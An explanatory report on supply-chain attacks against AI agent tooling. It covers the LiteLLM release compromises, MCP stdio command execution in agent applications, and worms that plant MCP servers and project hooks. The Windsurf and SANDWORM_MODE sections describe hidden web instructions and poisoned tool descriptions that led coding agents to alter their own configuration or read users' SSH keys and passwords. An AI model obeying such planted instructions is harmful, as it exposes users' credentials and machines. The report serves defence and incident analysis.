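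The next attacker got in through a different system. On 8 May, about six weeks after the first compromise, LiteLLM announced a public preview of a platform for managed agents. The company's own installation of its experimental Agent Platform let AI agents write code and propose changes on GitHub. For this, LiteLLM gave the platform an unrestricted GitHub token belonging to an owner of its whole GitHub organisation. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, by LiteLLM's director of security and one of its engineers (Jensen and Wang, 2026), traces the October compromise to this token.

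On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM committed a configuration file containing the platform's master key to a public repository. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. Overwriting a commit doesn't make a published key secret again, because someone may already have copied it and GitHub can still show the overwritten commit to people who know its identifier.

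On 10 October, 136 days later, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and take the owner's token, which gave access to every repository in the organisation. GitHub normally asks users to confirm their identity again before certain sensitive actions, but Jensen and Wang explain that this check does not apply to tokens from GitHub's command-line tool.

On the same day, at about 22:11 UTC, the attacker added commits to temporary branches of LiteLLM's repositories. These started workflows that sent out the pipeline's secrets, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights, which brought the number of stolen identities to three. The attacker deleted the two workflow runs minutes later, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). Keys for other internal systems also leaked, and the attacker showed most interest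 in those that gave access to paid language models.

Next, the attacker proposed a change to the release repository that looked like ordinary work, but the repository's strict approval rules blocked it. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the rules and pushed the change through. This happened on 21 October between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC. The altered pipeline took its source code from `Berri-AI/litellm`, which the attacker controlled, rather than from LiteLLM's own repository, `BerriAI/litellm`.

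A release still needed approval. Normally an authorised engineer starts it and the account tied to the office device approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had temporarily relaxed this rule to deliver bug fixes more often, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM's real pipeline then built the malicious code, signed it and published it as version 1.107.0.

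The package appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC and the container images followed at 11:46. By 11:54 the attacker had deleted the pipeline's records of the release. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06, but LiteLLM learned of the malicious release only shortly before 13:00 (6 a.m. in California). PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the people who had access to the Docker registry.

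Version 1.107.0 stole credentials and loaded tools for controlling the machine remotely, and it too used startup hooks. Because `pip` is itself a Python program, running it in an environment with a malicious startup hook would run the malware again. This includes `pip show litellm`, the command LiteLLM had suggested after the March attack for checking the installed version. In October, according to IT-Administrator, LiteLLM advised affected users to delete the malicious files from the command line before running `pip`.

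The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the version, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). Eriksen's estimate for npm suggests that scanners and mirrors can account for only a small part of these. But the count also includes repeated downloads by build systems, so press reports of "tens of thousands of users" probably overstate the number of people affected.

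Wiz found that the malware searched the gateway's database for the provider keys stored there. The Vanguard USA reports that within about four and a half hours, the attackers were testing victims' AWS keys and checking which models they could access. Wiz connected this to *LLMjacking*, in which criminals run language models at a victim's expense. A company that discovered the compromise at the end of the working day could have replaced its keys too late.

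Early news reports give a different origin for the GitHub tokens. According to Markovic and IT-Administrator, LiteLLM's theory at the time was that the attacker had found the tokens in the logs of one of its internal servers, which was open to the internet. Jensen and Wang's analysis of 23 October replaced that theory.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
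| Way in | Publishing tokens stolen through the Trivy scanner | Unrevoked master key, which led to three GitHub tokens |
| When the code ran | On import of the gateway's server file; with 1.82.8, also whenever Python started | Whenever Python started |
| Time available on PyPI | About 40 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Official Docker images | Not affected | Malicious for 2 hours 34 minutes |
| Estimated reach | Stolen data linked to 2,488 corporate domains | About 49,000 downloads |
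| Who detected it | Callum McMahon, FutureSearch | Lidor Machluf, Upwind |

### Why the repairs after March did not prevent October

LiteLLM designed its fixes mainly to prevent a repeat of the March attack. Dholakia and Jaff wanted users to be safe even if someone published with stolen registry credentials, altered a file in the registry or moved a version label after release. The October attacker instead got malicious code in before the build, and every later step worked as intended. Trusted publishing confirms that an upload comes from the right workflow, and this one did. The signature was LiteLLM's own, so anyone who verified the image as the company recommended should have seen the check succeed.

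Jensen and Wang doubt that the stricter approval rule would have stopped the attack, because the attacker held an owner's token and could have loosened or removed the rule without help. They believe the attacker used several identities mainly to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit logs. If they are right, relaxing the rule made the attack easier and harder to notice, but the owner's token was enough to carry it out.

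Some of the March measures were also incomplete. LiteLLM had deleted about 6,000 open branches so that attackers could not misuse them, but in October the attacker had permission to create new ones, and workflows on those branches could still read valuable secrets. The company had also set out to reduce the number of secrets in its pipeline, but the pipeline still held two engineers' GitHub tokens that an attacker could steal.

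The second attack was harder for users to avoid or notice. The official Docker image had been the safe choice in March, but in October it was compromised too, including under the general labels `latest` and `main-stable`. In March, McMahon had been able to point out that the release was missing from GitHub. In October, GitHub had clean source code labelled 1.107.0, so only comparing the published package with the source would have shown the difference.

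In both cases, a project that waited a day before accepting new releases would have avoided the malicious versions, which were on PyPI for less than two hours each time. A lock file would also have protected an existing project, as long as nobody updated it during those hours. After March, LiteLLM adopted a waiting period for the packages in its own pipeline. If everyone waited, though, fewer people would run new releases early enough to notice a problem. McMahon found the March attack because of a crash on a machine that had already installed the package. With fewer early users, automated scanners, which examine releases without using them, would have to find more of the attacks.

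After the October attack, LiteLLM removed all members from its GitHub organisation except one account that it was sure of, and began to revoke every token for every internal system. It introduced a new signing key on 23 October and switched to keyless signing on 15 November, according to its incident reports (*17 posts tagged with "incident-report"*). With keyless signing, an intruder can no longer steal a signing key and use it elsewhere. It would not have exposed version 1.107.0, because the signature would have named the real workflow in LiteLLM's real repository. Detecting a redirected pipeline requires checking where the workflow fetched its code.

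### Valid attestations on malicious packages

The Mini Shai-Hulud campaign of May 2026 showed the same limit in provenance attestations, because malicious packages in the campaign carried valid ones. Researchers at Aikido discovered it on 11 May. LiteLLM told its users that the campaign had released malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. It reached TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for web applications; Mistral AI, which develops language models; and Guardrails AI, whose software checks model outputs.

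An attacker can get a valid attestation for a malicious package without forging it. All steps of a build job usually run on the same temporary machine. If an attacker gets code into one step, for example through a build tool that the job downloads, that code can tamper with the package before the job creates the attestation. It may also be able to use the job's identity token to publish the attacker's own package. The attestation then correctly names the project's repository and workflow. A user who checks it can confirm that the package came from the project's pipeline, but may wrongly conclude that the maintainers intended its contents.

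Version 2.4.6 of `mistralai`, Mistral AI's Python library, contained malicious code. The code ran when a program imported the library, so a copy that was installed but never imported did no harm. LiteLLM sends requests to Mistral's service directly instead of using the library, so it never installed the malicious version.

The campaign's name recalls Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in September 2025. A package worm searches each infected machine for publishing credentials and uses them to release infected versions of the victim's packages. People who install those versions are infected too, and the worm spreads through any packages they maintain. The imitation package `langchain-core-mcp` also tried to spread this way. Trusted publishing makes this harder because a developer's laptop no longer needs to hold a publishing token. The worm has to get into a build job instead, but if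 it does, its releases can have valid attestations.

Agent tools themselves were also affected. A tampered Claude Code extension appeared on 29 October, and compromised releases of Microsoft Agent Framework appeared on 17 November. A compromised framework is especially useful to an attacker because companies install it both in the build jobs that test their agents and on the servers that run them. Malicious code may be able to obtain fresh identity tokens in both places.

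Build jobs and cloud servers use identity tokens for more than publishing. A cloud provider can accept a token as proof of which job or server is making a request, and return temporary access to databases, files or AI models. The tokens expire within minutes or hours, but malicious code running inside the job or server can request new ones for as long as it runs. It can exchange each one for access immediately, and that access may outlast the job.

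This also changes cleanup, because a company can replace a stolen stored password but has nothing comparable to replace after the theft of an identity token. It has to stop the malicious code, end any temporary access that is still valid, and search the cloud provider's logs for what the job or server did in the meantime. This search may be difficult because the attacker's requests come from the same identity as the legitimate ones.

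## Configuration files that start programs

An MCP client runs whatever command a stdio server entry contains, so an attacker who can change an agent's configuration doesn't need to publish a package. If the mail server's entry named the calculator instead of `npx`, the client would open the calculator and only then, after receiving no MCP reply, report that it could not connect to the server.

A configuration entry that starts a program is harmless when users write it themselves, because they can already run any program on their own computers. It becomes dangerous when one person writes the entry and another person's machine runs it. Many agent applications are web services with a settings page for adding MCP servers. If that page accepts stdio entries, a visitor can enter a command and the company's server will run it. The visitor then has initial access to that server and to any model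 keys, databases and other users' conversations that the service can reach.

### From GPT Researcher to the official MCP libraries

In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described this behaviour as a critical vulnerability at the core of MCP. The company's work began with GPT Researcher, an open-source program whose agents search for information and write reports. Users could add their own stdio server by entering a command and its arguments. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that any system command the researchers entered ran on the machine hosting the program. The command ran even though the MCP server failed to start and the user saw an error.

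GPT Researcher connects to MCP through `langchain-mcp-adapters`, so the researchers first suspected LangChain's code. They found that the adapter passes the command and arguments unchanged to Anthropic's official MCP library, which starts the program. The official libraries for other languages, including TypeScript, Java and Rust, behave the same way.

OX Security then looked for other products that passed outsiders' input to this code. It sent their makers more than 30 reports, and its announcement lists ten products with CVE numbers, which are public identifiers for software vulnerabilities.

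| Product | How the attacker's command got in | CVE number | Status in April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT Researcher | Web interface | CVE-2025-65720 | Reported |
| LiteLLM | Server configuration, with a login | CVE-2026-30623 | Patched |
| Agent Zero | Web interface, no login | CVE-2026-30624 | Reported |
| Fay Framework | Web interface, no login | CVE-2026-30618 | Reported |
| Bisheng | Web interface, with a login open to anyone | CVE-2026-33224 | Patched |
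| Langchain-Chatchat | Web interface, no login | CVE-2026-30617 | Reported |
| Jaaz | Web interface, no login | CVE-2026-33224 | Reported |
| Upsonic | Arguments to a permitted command | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning |
| Windsurf | Hidden instructions to the coding agent | CVE-2026-30615 | Reported |
| DocsGPT | Altered request that switched the transport to stdio | CVE-2026-26015 | Patched |

The list contains nine different CVE numbers because Bisheng and Jaaz have the same one, which is probably a mistake. Langchain-Chatchat builds on LangChain but is an independent project.

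Some of these developers had considered the risk, or at least had not meant to offer stdio. Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory, showed only remote connection types on its settings page, but its server still accepted stdio entries. The researchers altered the request that the page sent to test a connection, and their command ran on Letta's production servers. Flowise, a visual tool for building agents, allowed only certain commands and removed special characters, but one of the allowed commands was `npx`, which has an option to run any other command. An article on longform.social reports the same gap in Upsonic.

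Maintainers were sometimes slow to respond to vulnerability reports. Langflow, a similar tool owned by IBM, gave a session token to anyone who opened its page, so a stranger could add a server without logging in. OX Security reported this on 11 January, and Langflow's maintainers first acknowledged the report directly on 18 March.

### What 200,000 instances and 150 million downloads measure

News reports mostly repeated OX Security's largest numbers, 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The download figure covers the supply chain built on the official MCP libraries. Like other download counts, it overstates the number of users. It also includes every program in which only the owner can write a server entry, and OX Security's attack doesn't let anyone do anything to those programs that they couldn't already do.

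VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that the researchers extrapolated the figure of 200,000 from about 7,000 servers they found on the public internet. OX Security's announcement gives no basis for the multiplier of nearly 29. The 7,000 is a count of reachable servers, not of systems that an attacker could take over. The code that launches commands is in the client, so an MCP server that only answers web requests doesn't need to run it. An application is at risk if outsiders can pass a configuration entry to its client, and a scan for reachable servers doesn't show whether they can.

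Two smaller numbers are better evidence. The researchers ran commands on six live production platforms, which proves that real companies had made the mistake. They also found more than 915 Langflow installations on the public internet. The attack on Langflow should have worked on any installation that ran an affected version, unless its owner had put their own login page in front of it.

### Whether MCP or the application should check the command

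Anthropic and LangChain told OX Security that this was expected behaviour. According to ITPro, Anthropic saw no valid vulnerability because the attack required "explicit user permission for the file change". This reasoning is reasonable for a coding assistant that asks before it edits its own configuration, but it doesn't apply to the GPT Researcher case, where nobody edits a file and the user who supplies the command is the attacker.

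OX Security also reports that Anthropic called the launch behaviour a secure default and said that developers were responsible for checking inputs. VentureBeat cautions that this wording comes from OX Security and that the only word Anthropic put on record was "expected". The longer statement in ITPro's article also came through OX Security. According to the article on longform.social, other maintainers, including FastMCP, AWS, NVIDIA and the makers of several coding assistants, considered the behaviour intended or declined to change it because other controls reduced the risk.

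The maintainers have a good argument. The stdio transport exists to start a program, and practically every programming language has a function that does the same. A library receives only the text of the command, which looks the same whether a developer or a stranger wrote it. Only the application's developers can tell where the text came from. According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, ARMO, another security company, argued that a stdio entry is no more dangerous than `npm install`.

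ARMO's comparison works well for a developer on a personal laptop. For a public web service, it shows that the service is at fault, since people would blame a website that let strangers install any npm package on its server, not npm. Few developers would build such a page, but quite a few built the MCP equivalent, presumably because it looked like an ordinary settings form. Because so many teams made the same mistake with the same library, the library's design is probably part of the cause.

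OX Security proposed that the official libraries accept only commands from an approved list, start only servers described in a manifest (a file that declares in advance what may run), or refuse to run arbitrary commands unless the developer sets an option with "unsafe" in its name. It claims that one such change would immediately protect every product built on the libraries.

Its own results make that doubtful for a list of approved commands. A useful list has to include `npx`, `uvx` or `python`, because most MCP servers start with one of them, and each can run almost anything if the attacker also controls the arguments. Flowise had such a list, and the researchers bypassed it in one step. The "unsafe" option would not block an attack either, but it would make the danger visible to the developer and anyone reviewing the code. The most reliable proposal is for the developer to write complete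 entries and let users choose among them by name, so that no user supplies a command or its arguments. Applications can do this without any change to MCP.

The exploitable flaws are therefore in the applications, and "a vulnerability at the core of MCP" is an exaggeration. Still, MCP's maintainers could have made the mistake less common with little effort. A warning in the documentation is weaker protection than an option that developers have to set.

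Anthropic's response to OX Security's report was mostly a warning. It updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters, according to ITPro. The Model Context Protocol's security policy, as it stood in July 2026, says that a malicious stdio server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that the transport "is not a sandbox". Companies that run servers with reduced permissions have to enforce the separation themselves. The policy still treats a flaw in the official libraries as a vulnerability if an attacker can reach it over a remote transport. However, in the cases OX Security found on web services, the attacker's command came through the application's own web interface.

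LangChain's new bridge rejects plain strings that are not web addresses, which blocks a related way to launch a local file. The larger changes were in individual applications such as LiteLLM.

### LiteLLM's connection test

LiteLLM's gateway can connect to MCP servers as well as language models. Administrators can test the connection to a new server before saving it. For a stdio entry, the test runs the entry's command. According to LiteLLM's advisory on GitHub (2026), dated 25 April, saving a server required an administrator's role but testing one did not. The two test endpoints accepted any valid gateway key, including the low-privilege keys that companies give to ordinary users. Anyone with such a key could therefore run a command on the gateway's machine by submitting an entry for testing.

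This flaw, CVE-2026-42271, works entirely through the stdio launch feature. It overlaps with CVE-2026-30623, the number LiteLLM uses in its response to OX Security's report for the same test endpoints and the function for saving servers. LiteLLM fixed both flaws in version 1.83.7.

LiteLLM told its users that nobody could exploit the flaw without a valid key. That was correct in April but not for long, because the key check depended on Starlette, a Python library that LiteLLM uses to handle web requests. On 26 May, researchers disclosed a flaw in Starlette called BadHost (CVE-2026-48710). Starlette did not properly check the part of a request that names the website it is meant for. *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710*, an advisory from the security company Horizon3.ai, reports that its researchers combined the two flaws on 1 June and ran commands on LiteLLM gateways without a key.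 This worked on LiteLLM versions 1.74.2 to 1.83.6 with Starlette 1.0.0 or older.

A week later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added CVE-2026-42271 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It gave federal agencies until 22 June to address it, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). When CISA listed the flaw, the fix had been public for more than six weeks, and nobody had published details of the attacks.

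Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on the company's LiteLLM honeypots, decoy systems that record what attackers do. Attackers submitted a stdio entry whose command was a short Python script. The script downloaded and started a cryptominer, a program that uses the victim's processors to earn cryptocurrency. The script then sent LiteLLM the reply that a genuine MCP server would send, so the connection test reported success. Attackers also used the protocol to retrieve the output of their commands, which they put in the description of a made-up tool. An administrator who looked only for failed connection tests would have missed these attacks.

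Honeypot attacks show that attackers use a method, but not that anyone suffered damage. On 26 August, Microsoft (2026) reported an intrusion into a real LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft saw the gateway process start the attackers' commands and concluded with high confidence that they had probably entered through the exposed gateway. It did not observe the first request, but the activity it saw is consistent with the combined use of the two flaws.

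The attackers first read the gateway's environment variables, which held keys for model providers, LiteLLM's master key and the login for its database. They used that login to copy the database tables that hold the model settings and the keys LiteLLM had issued to its users. They also installed a miner, removed scheduled jobs belonging to rival miners, and added an SSH key to a service account so they could return. Updating LiteLLM would have closed the original way in but left that SSH key in place, and the stolen provider keys would have kept working until somebody replaced them.

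The fix in LiteLLM 1.83.7 has two parts. It accepts stdio entries only if they start one of seven programs, including `npx`, `python`, `docker` and `node`, and it restricts the test addresses to administrators. LiteLLM checks the program when a user submits an entry and again at launch, so it also blocks unlisted commands in older saved entries. But the miner that Wiz recorded was started by Python, which is on the list, so only the administrator restriction would have stopped an ordinary key holder. The list mainly prevents crude attempts, and anyone who obtains an administrator's key can still run code through a listed program.

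Any product with a similar test button could have the same weakness. Wiz points out that a program that tests a configuration by running its command is at risk whenever an attacker can reach the test.

### A rogue server in five coding assistants

On a developer's machine, a stdio entry is normally in a text file in the home folder, and any program running under the developer's account can change it. The coding agent may be one of these programs. In the Windsurf case from OX Security's list, a developer copied a harmless-looking prompt from an attacker's website. When Windsurf fetched the site, it received different content that contained hidden instructions. The agent then added a stdio entry to its own configuration, and the editor ran the command immediately, without showing the developer the change. OX Security calls this a zero-click attack, which is a loose use of the term because the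 developer had to visit the site and copy the prompt. But the developer had no chance to refuse the new server, and Anthropic's argument about user permission depends on users having that chance.

Malware can write a configuration file directly. Socket, a security company, found a worm in 19 npm packages in February 2026 and describes it in *SANDWORM_MODE*. The packages' names imitated popular tools, and three resembled Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The packages worked as expected, but when a program loaded one, hidden code collected passwords, registry tokens and cryptocurrency keys, and sent the cryptocurrency keys out at once. The rest of the malware waited 48 to 96 hours on a developer's machine but started immediately on a build system, which might exist for only a few minutes.

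In this second stage, the worm created a hidden folder with an ordinary-sounding name such as `.dev-utils` and put a small MCP server in it. It then looked for the configuration files of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, the VS Code extension Continue, and Windsurf, and added the server to each one it found. Each new entry had the same format as one a user would write. The server offered three tools that appeared to help with programming, but their descriptions contained instructions for the model to read the user's SSH keys and cloud passwords and pass them to the tool.

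The worm's code was already running under the developer's account and could read all those files itself, but there are two plausible reasons for it to add an MCP server. The assistant starts the server again in every new session, so deleting the npm package does not stop it. File reads by the assistant also look like normal work, because coding assistants read files and run commands all day.

Security companies have had trouble with this. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) reports that its engineers studied 14 things the worm did and found a usable signal for nine, but only two were distinctive enough to show customers as alerts. Assistants write configuration files and start processes under the same parent program as the worm, and build systems publish packages and push commits as it did. Because of the delay, a company's records of the original installation might also be gone by the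 time the suspicious behaviour began.

The worm used a setting in Git, the version control program, in a similar way. Git can copy template files into each new repository, including hooks, which are scripts that run at certain moments, such as before a commit. The worm added its own hooks to the template, so every repository the developer later created or copied to the machine would contain them, even if no infected package was involved.

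How much harm the worm did is unclear, and none of the reports gives a number of victims. Socket found a mode for testing the worm on a local package registry and a disabled function for wiping the user's home folder, and concluded that the operator was still testing the worm. npm removed the packages, and GitHub and Cloudflare shut down accounts and services that the attackers had used.

Deleting the packages was not enough for anyone who had installed them. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* reports Socket's advice to replace all credentials, inspect the Git templates and look for unfamiliar entries in the configuration of every coding assistant. For the last check, users need to know which servers they added themselves, and working that out may take some effort on a machine with five assistants.

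### Projects that run code when a developer opens them

SANDWORM_MODE changed configuration in the developer's home folder. Coding tools also read settings from the project folder, which teams share along with the rest of the project on GitHub. Claude Code's project settings can contain hooks, which are commands that run at events such as the start of a session. VS Code's can contain tasks, which can start as soon as somebody opens the folder. Teams use hooks and tasks for routine jobs like preparing a test environment, but anyone who can change the repository can also use them to run a program on colleagues' machines.

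The worm ChainDrop used both. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) reports that the company discovered it on 4 August, after attackers had compromised the maintainer of `keyv`, a JavaScript storage library with more than 600 million downloads in the previous month. The worm used stolen npm tokens to publish infected versions of other packages if the tokens allowed publishing without a second login step. It had infected more than 400 packages by the time of the report.

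These packages used an installation script, as many earlier npm attacks did, but the worm's spread through project files was newer. If the worm found a certain kind of GitHub token on an infected machine, it added a Claude Code session hook and a VS Code folder task to every repository that the token could change, on up to 50 branches of each. A colleague's machine could then be infected when they opened the project, even if they didn't install any package.

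Installation scripts and project hooks need different defences. Elastic Security Labs recommends npm 12 or later, which blocks such scripts by default. It doesn't block a hook in a project folder, because Claude Code or VS Code runs that command without npm. Waiting a few days before accepting new package versions doesn't help either, since the hook arrives with the team's own changes, which developers usually fetch every morning.

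VS Code asks whether to trust a folder the first time a user opens it. This helps protect against a stranger's repository, but ChainDrop's files arrived as an ordinary update to projects that the team had probably trusted for years.

The commits were also easy to overlook because their author name was `claude` and their message was "chore: update config", which is about what a coding agent would write after a minor change. The worm used the same wording each time, so teams can search for it. They have to search all branches, since a developer who later switches to an old branch could still trigger a hook that the team removed only from the main branch.

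Elastic Security Labs also tells victims to revoke every GitHub token from an affected machine. To discourage this, the attackers stored a message next to the stolen token, in which they claimed that blocking the token would crash customers' production servers. Elastic Security Labs treats the message as intimidation.

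## Servers that change after installation

The same configuration entry can start different code from one month to the next. Suppose a developer approves the mail server in January after reading its description and perhaps some of its source. In February, the unchanged entry still gives the agent a tool called `send_email`, but the tool may run different code.

If the publisher releases a new version, the package runner can fetch it at the next start unless the entry names an exact version. Such an update added the email-copying line to `postmark-mcp`. *Pin your MCP server versions*, a guide from the software vendor Archestra, recommends writing the exact version into the entry, as in `some-mcp-server@1.2.3`, so that version 1.2.4 doesn't run until somebody edits the number.

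The server's dependencies may also have changed while its own version stayed the same. A package usually specifies a range of versions for each package it needs, such as "2.0 or later", so two people who install version 1.2.3 of the mail server a week apart can be running different code.

With a remote server, the user has only a web address. The operator can replace the program behind it at any time without changing anything on the user's machine. The operator can also move the service to another host or sell the domain. If the domain is sold, the new owner receives the requests and any access tokens sent with them.

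### What a client can notice

The client receives the tool list from the server, so it can compare the current list with the one the user approved. Under the 2026-07-28 specification, a server states how long a client may keep a copy of the list before fetching it again, according to the release announcement of the Model Context Protocol (2026). To learn of changes sooner, a client has to subscribe to notifications, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. A malicious server can withhold those notifications, so comparing the lists is the safer check. The comparison is also more useful under the new specification, because tool lists may no longer vary from one connection to the next, so a difference usually means that the publisher changed something.

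A client can detect changes to a server's tool list by storing a *hash* of the approved version. A hash is a short string computed from some data, and practically any change to the data gives a different hash. If the hash changes, the client can show the user the new descriptions and ask for approval again. This catches a rewritten description or an added input, but not a change in what the tool does.

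In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools' responses change even when the server's version does not. They pinned the versions of 16 published servers and called 59 tools from them eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave responses that differed from those recorded earlier, three of them after the same versions were reinstalled. These changes need not be malicious, since a tool's responses can also change when an online service it relies on changes.

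One proposed check records a tool's responses to a set of test calls when the user approves it, then later repeats a secret selection of those calls. In an experiment with 16 agent tasks, the check reduced the number of tasks affected by altered tools from 15 to 9. It can't detect a tool that secretly sends data elsewhere but still returns the usual response, as `postmark-mcp` did. It is also awkward for tools with side effects, because testing `send_email` requires sending an email.

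The official MCP registry, the public directory that lists servers by name, could be an independent record of changes. Publishers can't alter the metadata of a published version, so they must publish a new version record to list a new remote address. A client that reads the registry can therefore find both the old address and the new one. For one type of downloadable bundle, the record must include a hash of the file, although the registry doesn't check the hash itself.

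However, the registry doesn't record tool definitions, because its format has no place for them. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) found none in 72,606 version records. A publisher can add tools, remove them or rewrite the descriptions that the model reads, and the registry entry will look the same. Such changes are common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed servers on npm and Smithery and found that 32.5% of the tools in the first versions had changed by the latest ones, and another 22.1% were gone.

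### A census of the registry

Kraishan downloaded the entire registry in August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers and its oldest version records were eleven months old. Kraishan compared each version with the next for the 8,900 servers that had more than one version, a total of 37,160 comparisons. In a separate search for security flaws, Kraishan fetched source code from GitHub for 14,353 servers, about two thirds of the registry, but did not run any of them.

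Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% changed their description, packages or remote address at least once. Kraishan found *silent drift* in 40.6%, meaning that what a server advertises or where it connects changed while its identifiers stayed the same. Across the whole registry, including servers with only one version, the shares are about 21% and 17%.

Drift is "silent" when a server keeps its name and a user would have to compare its records to see the difference. The version number still changes, since every change to a record requires a new version. Most silent drift appeared harmless. About nine in ten of the servers with silent drift had rewritten their description, and a corrected spelling mistake counts as much as a new purpose. Because the census counts such corrections but could not count changes in the tools, 40.6% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many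 servers began to behave differently.

The most serious kind of silent drift was a move to another host. Kraishan found that 370 of the 8,900 servers (4.2%) had changed the host in their remote address. The share among remote servers must be higher, because many of the 8,900 run only on the user's machine and have no remote address.

Kraishan believes that most of the moves were routine, such as a change of hosting company. But an attacker who took over a publisher's account could make the same change, and the registry entry would look the same. Kraishan says installed clients get no notice of the new host. A client that copied the address into its settings will keep using the old host, while one that looks up the server's name again will connect to the new one.

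Kraishan proposes that the registry record tool definitions and treat a new host as a change that needs the user's consent. Until the registry does this, a client can store the host at the first connection and warn the user if it changes. Some warnings would be false alarms, but any one user should rarely see them, since there were a few hundred host changes across the whole registry in eleven months.

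Of the servers that changed, half first did so on the day they were published. Some of these changes were probably publishers correcting their first attempt. Still, a user's review of a brand-new server is quite likely to be out of date soon.

### Drift, popularity and severe flaws

Kraishan's scanner searched the source code for 31 patterns that suggest a security flaw, such as a server that accepts connections from any machine without a login. Among servers with several versions, those with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. For example, if 10% of the stable servers had such a finding, about 25% of the drifting ones would.

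This doesn't show that drift causes flaws. Kraishan suggests that careless development causes both, which is plausible. Code size could also explain the link. Larger code bases give the scanner more text to match and had much higher odds of a finding in Kraishan's other analysis, but the drift comparison did not adjust for size. Drift is therefore an easy way to pick out servers for closer inspection, but it isn't a good reason to reject them.

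Popularity offers little protection. After adjusting for code size, age and several other traits, each near-tripling of a server's GitHub stars was associated with 22% lower odds of a high-severity finding. Without that adjustment, the number of stars had practically no correlation with the number of findings. The most popular tenth of servers had the lowest rate of high-severity findings, at 7.5%, and the second-least popular tenth had the highest, at 18.6%.

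Kraishan suspects that servers in this second-lowest group get enough attention for people to use them but not enough for anyone to review them. That is unlikely, because the study found 7,156 servers with no stars. All servers in the lowest few groups therefore have zero stars, and popularity can't explain the differences between those groups.

TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* examined 9,695 servers and similarly found that popularity, recent activity and the "verified" badges in server directories were not reliable signs of security.

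### Correcting for the scanner's mistakes

A pattern-based scanner raises many false alarms. To measure how many, Kraishan checked 42 findings by hand for each of the seven types of flaw the scanner found. The share that were real is the scanner's *precision*. Multiplying the precision by the share of servers flagged gives a corrected estimate of the share that have the flaw.

The scanner flagged 1,373 of 14,353 servers, or 9.57%, as open to the network without a login or similar protection. Of the 42 findings Kraishan checked, 30 were real, a precision of 0.71. The corrected figure is 9.57% × 0.71, or about 6.8%, roughly 980 servers.

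| Type of flaw | Observed | Precision | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network exposure without authentication | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Dependency with no fixed version | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
| Fetching web addresses without checking them | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command or code injection | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Broader permissions than the task needs | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Insecure handling of passwords and keys | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
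| Passing on a caller's access token | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | 0% | Not measurable | Not measurable |

The correction has the largest effect on command injection, reducing its share to a sixth of what was observed. Command injection is possible only if an outsider's text can reach the command, which a pattern search can hardly establish. Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of servers have at least one high-severity flaw, down from 11.1% before the correction.

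Kraishan calls the corrected figures lower bounds because the scanner also misses flaws. Two of 120 files that it had not flagged contained a real flaw. The average repository in the study had about 19 files, so if the 120 files were typical, the scanner could have missed a flaw in a large share of the servers. Both missed flaws involved passing on access tokens, so the 0.54% figure for that type is probably much too low.

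Other scanners have similar problems. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) found that existing scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky, but fewer than half of the manually checked alerts were real. The scanners also disagreed with one another.

An earlier study, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025), found general security flaws in 42 of 583 servers (7.2%), and a separate scanner flagged tool poisoning in four of 73 (5.5%). Both percentages are often quoted as shares of 1,899 servers, and the abstract of the April 2026 version by Hasan and colleagues still gives them next to that number. The study collected 1,899 servers in March 2025 but analysed only the 583 with at least ten stars. It ran the tool-poisoning scanner on a random sample of 83, and the scanner worked for 73. With so few cases, the true share of poisoned servers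 among the 583 could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%, even if all four alerts were correct.

The 7.2% from Hasan and colleagues and Kraishan's 7.6% measure different things. The most common flaw Hasan and colleagues found was exposed passwords and keys, which Kraishan did not class as high severity. The studies differ more on tool poisoning. Hasan and colleagues reported four potential cases in 73 servers, while Kraishan found none in 14,353 using a scanner that recognises only openly worded instructions and would miss disguised ones. Neither number is therefore a good estimate of how common poisoning is.

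### Three months of registry entries

Kraishan's census shows how much servers had changed by one date. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked changes in the same registry using 120 copies saved between 30 April and 28 July 2026. The registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers in those 89 days.

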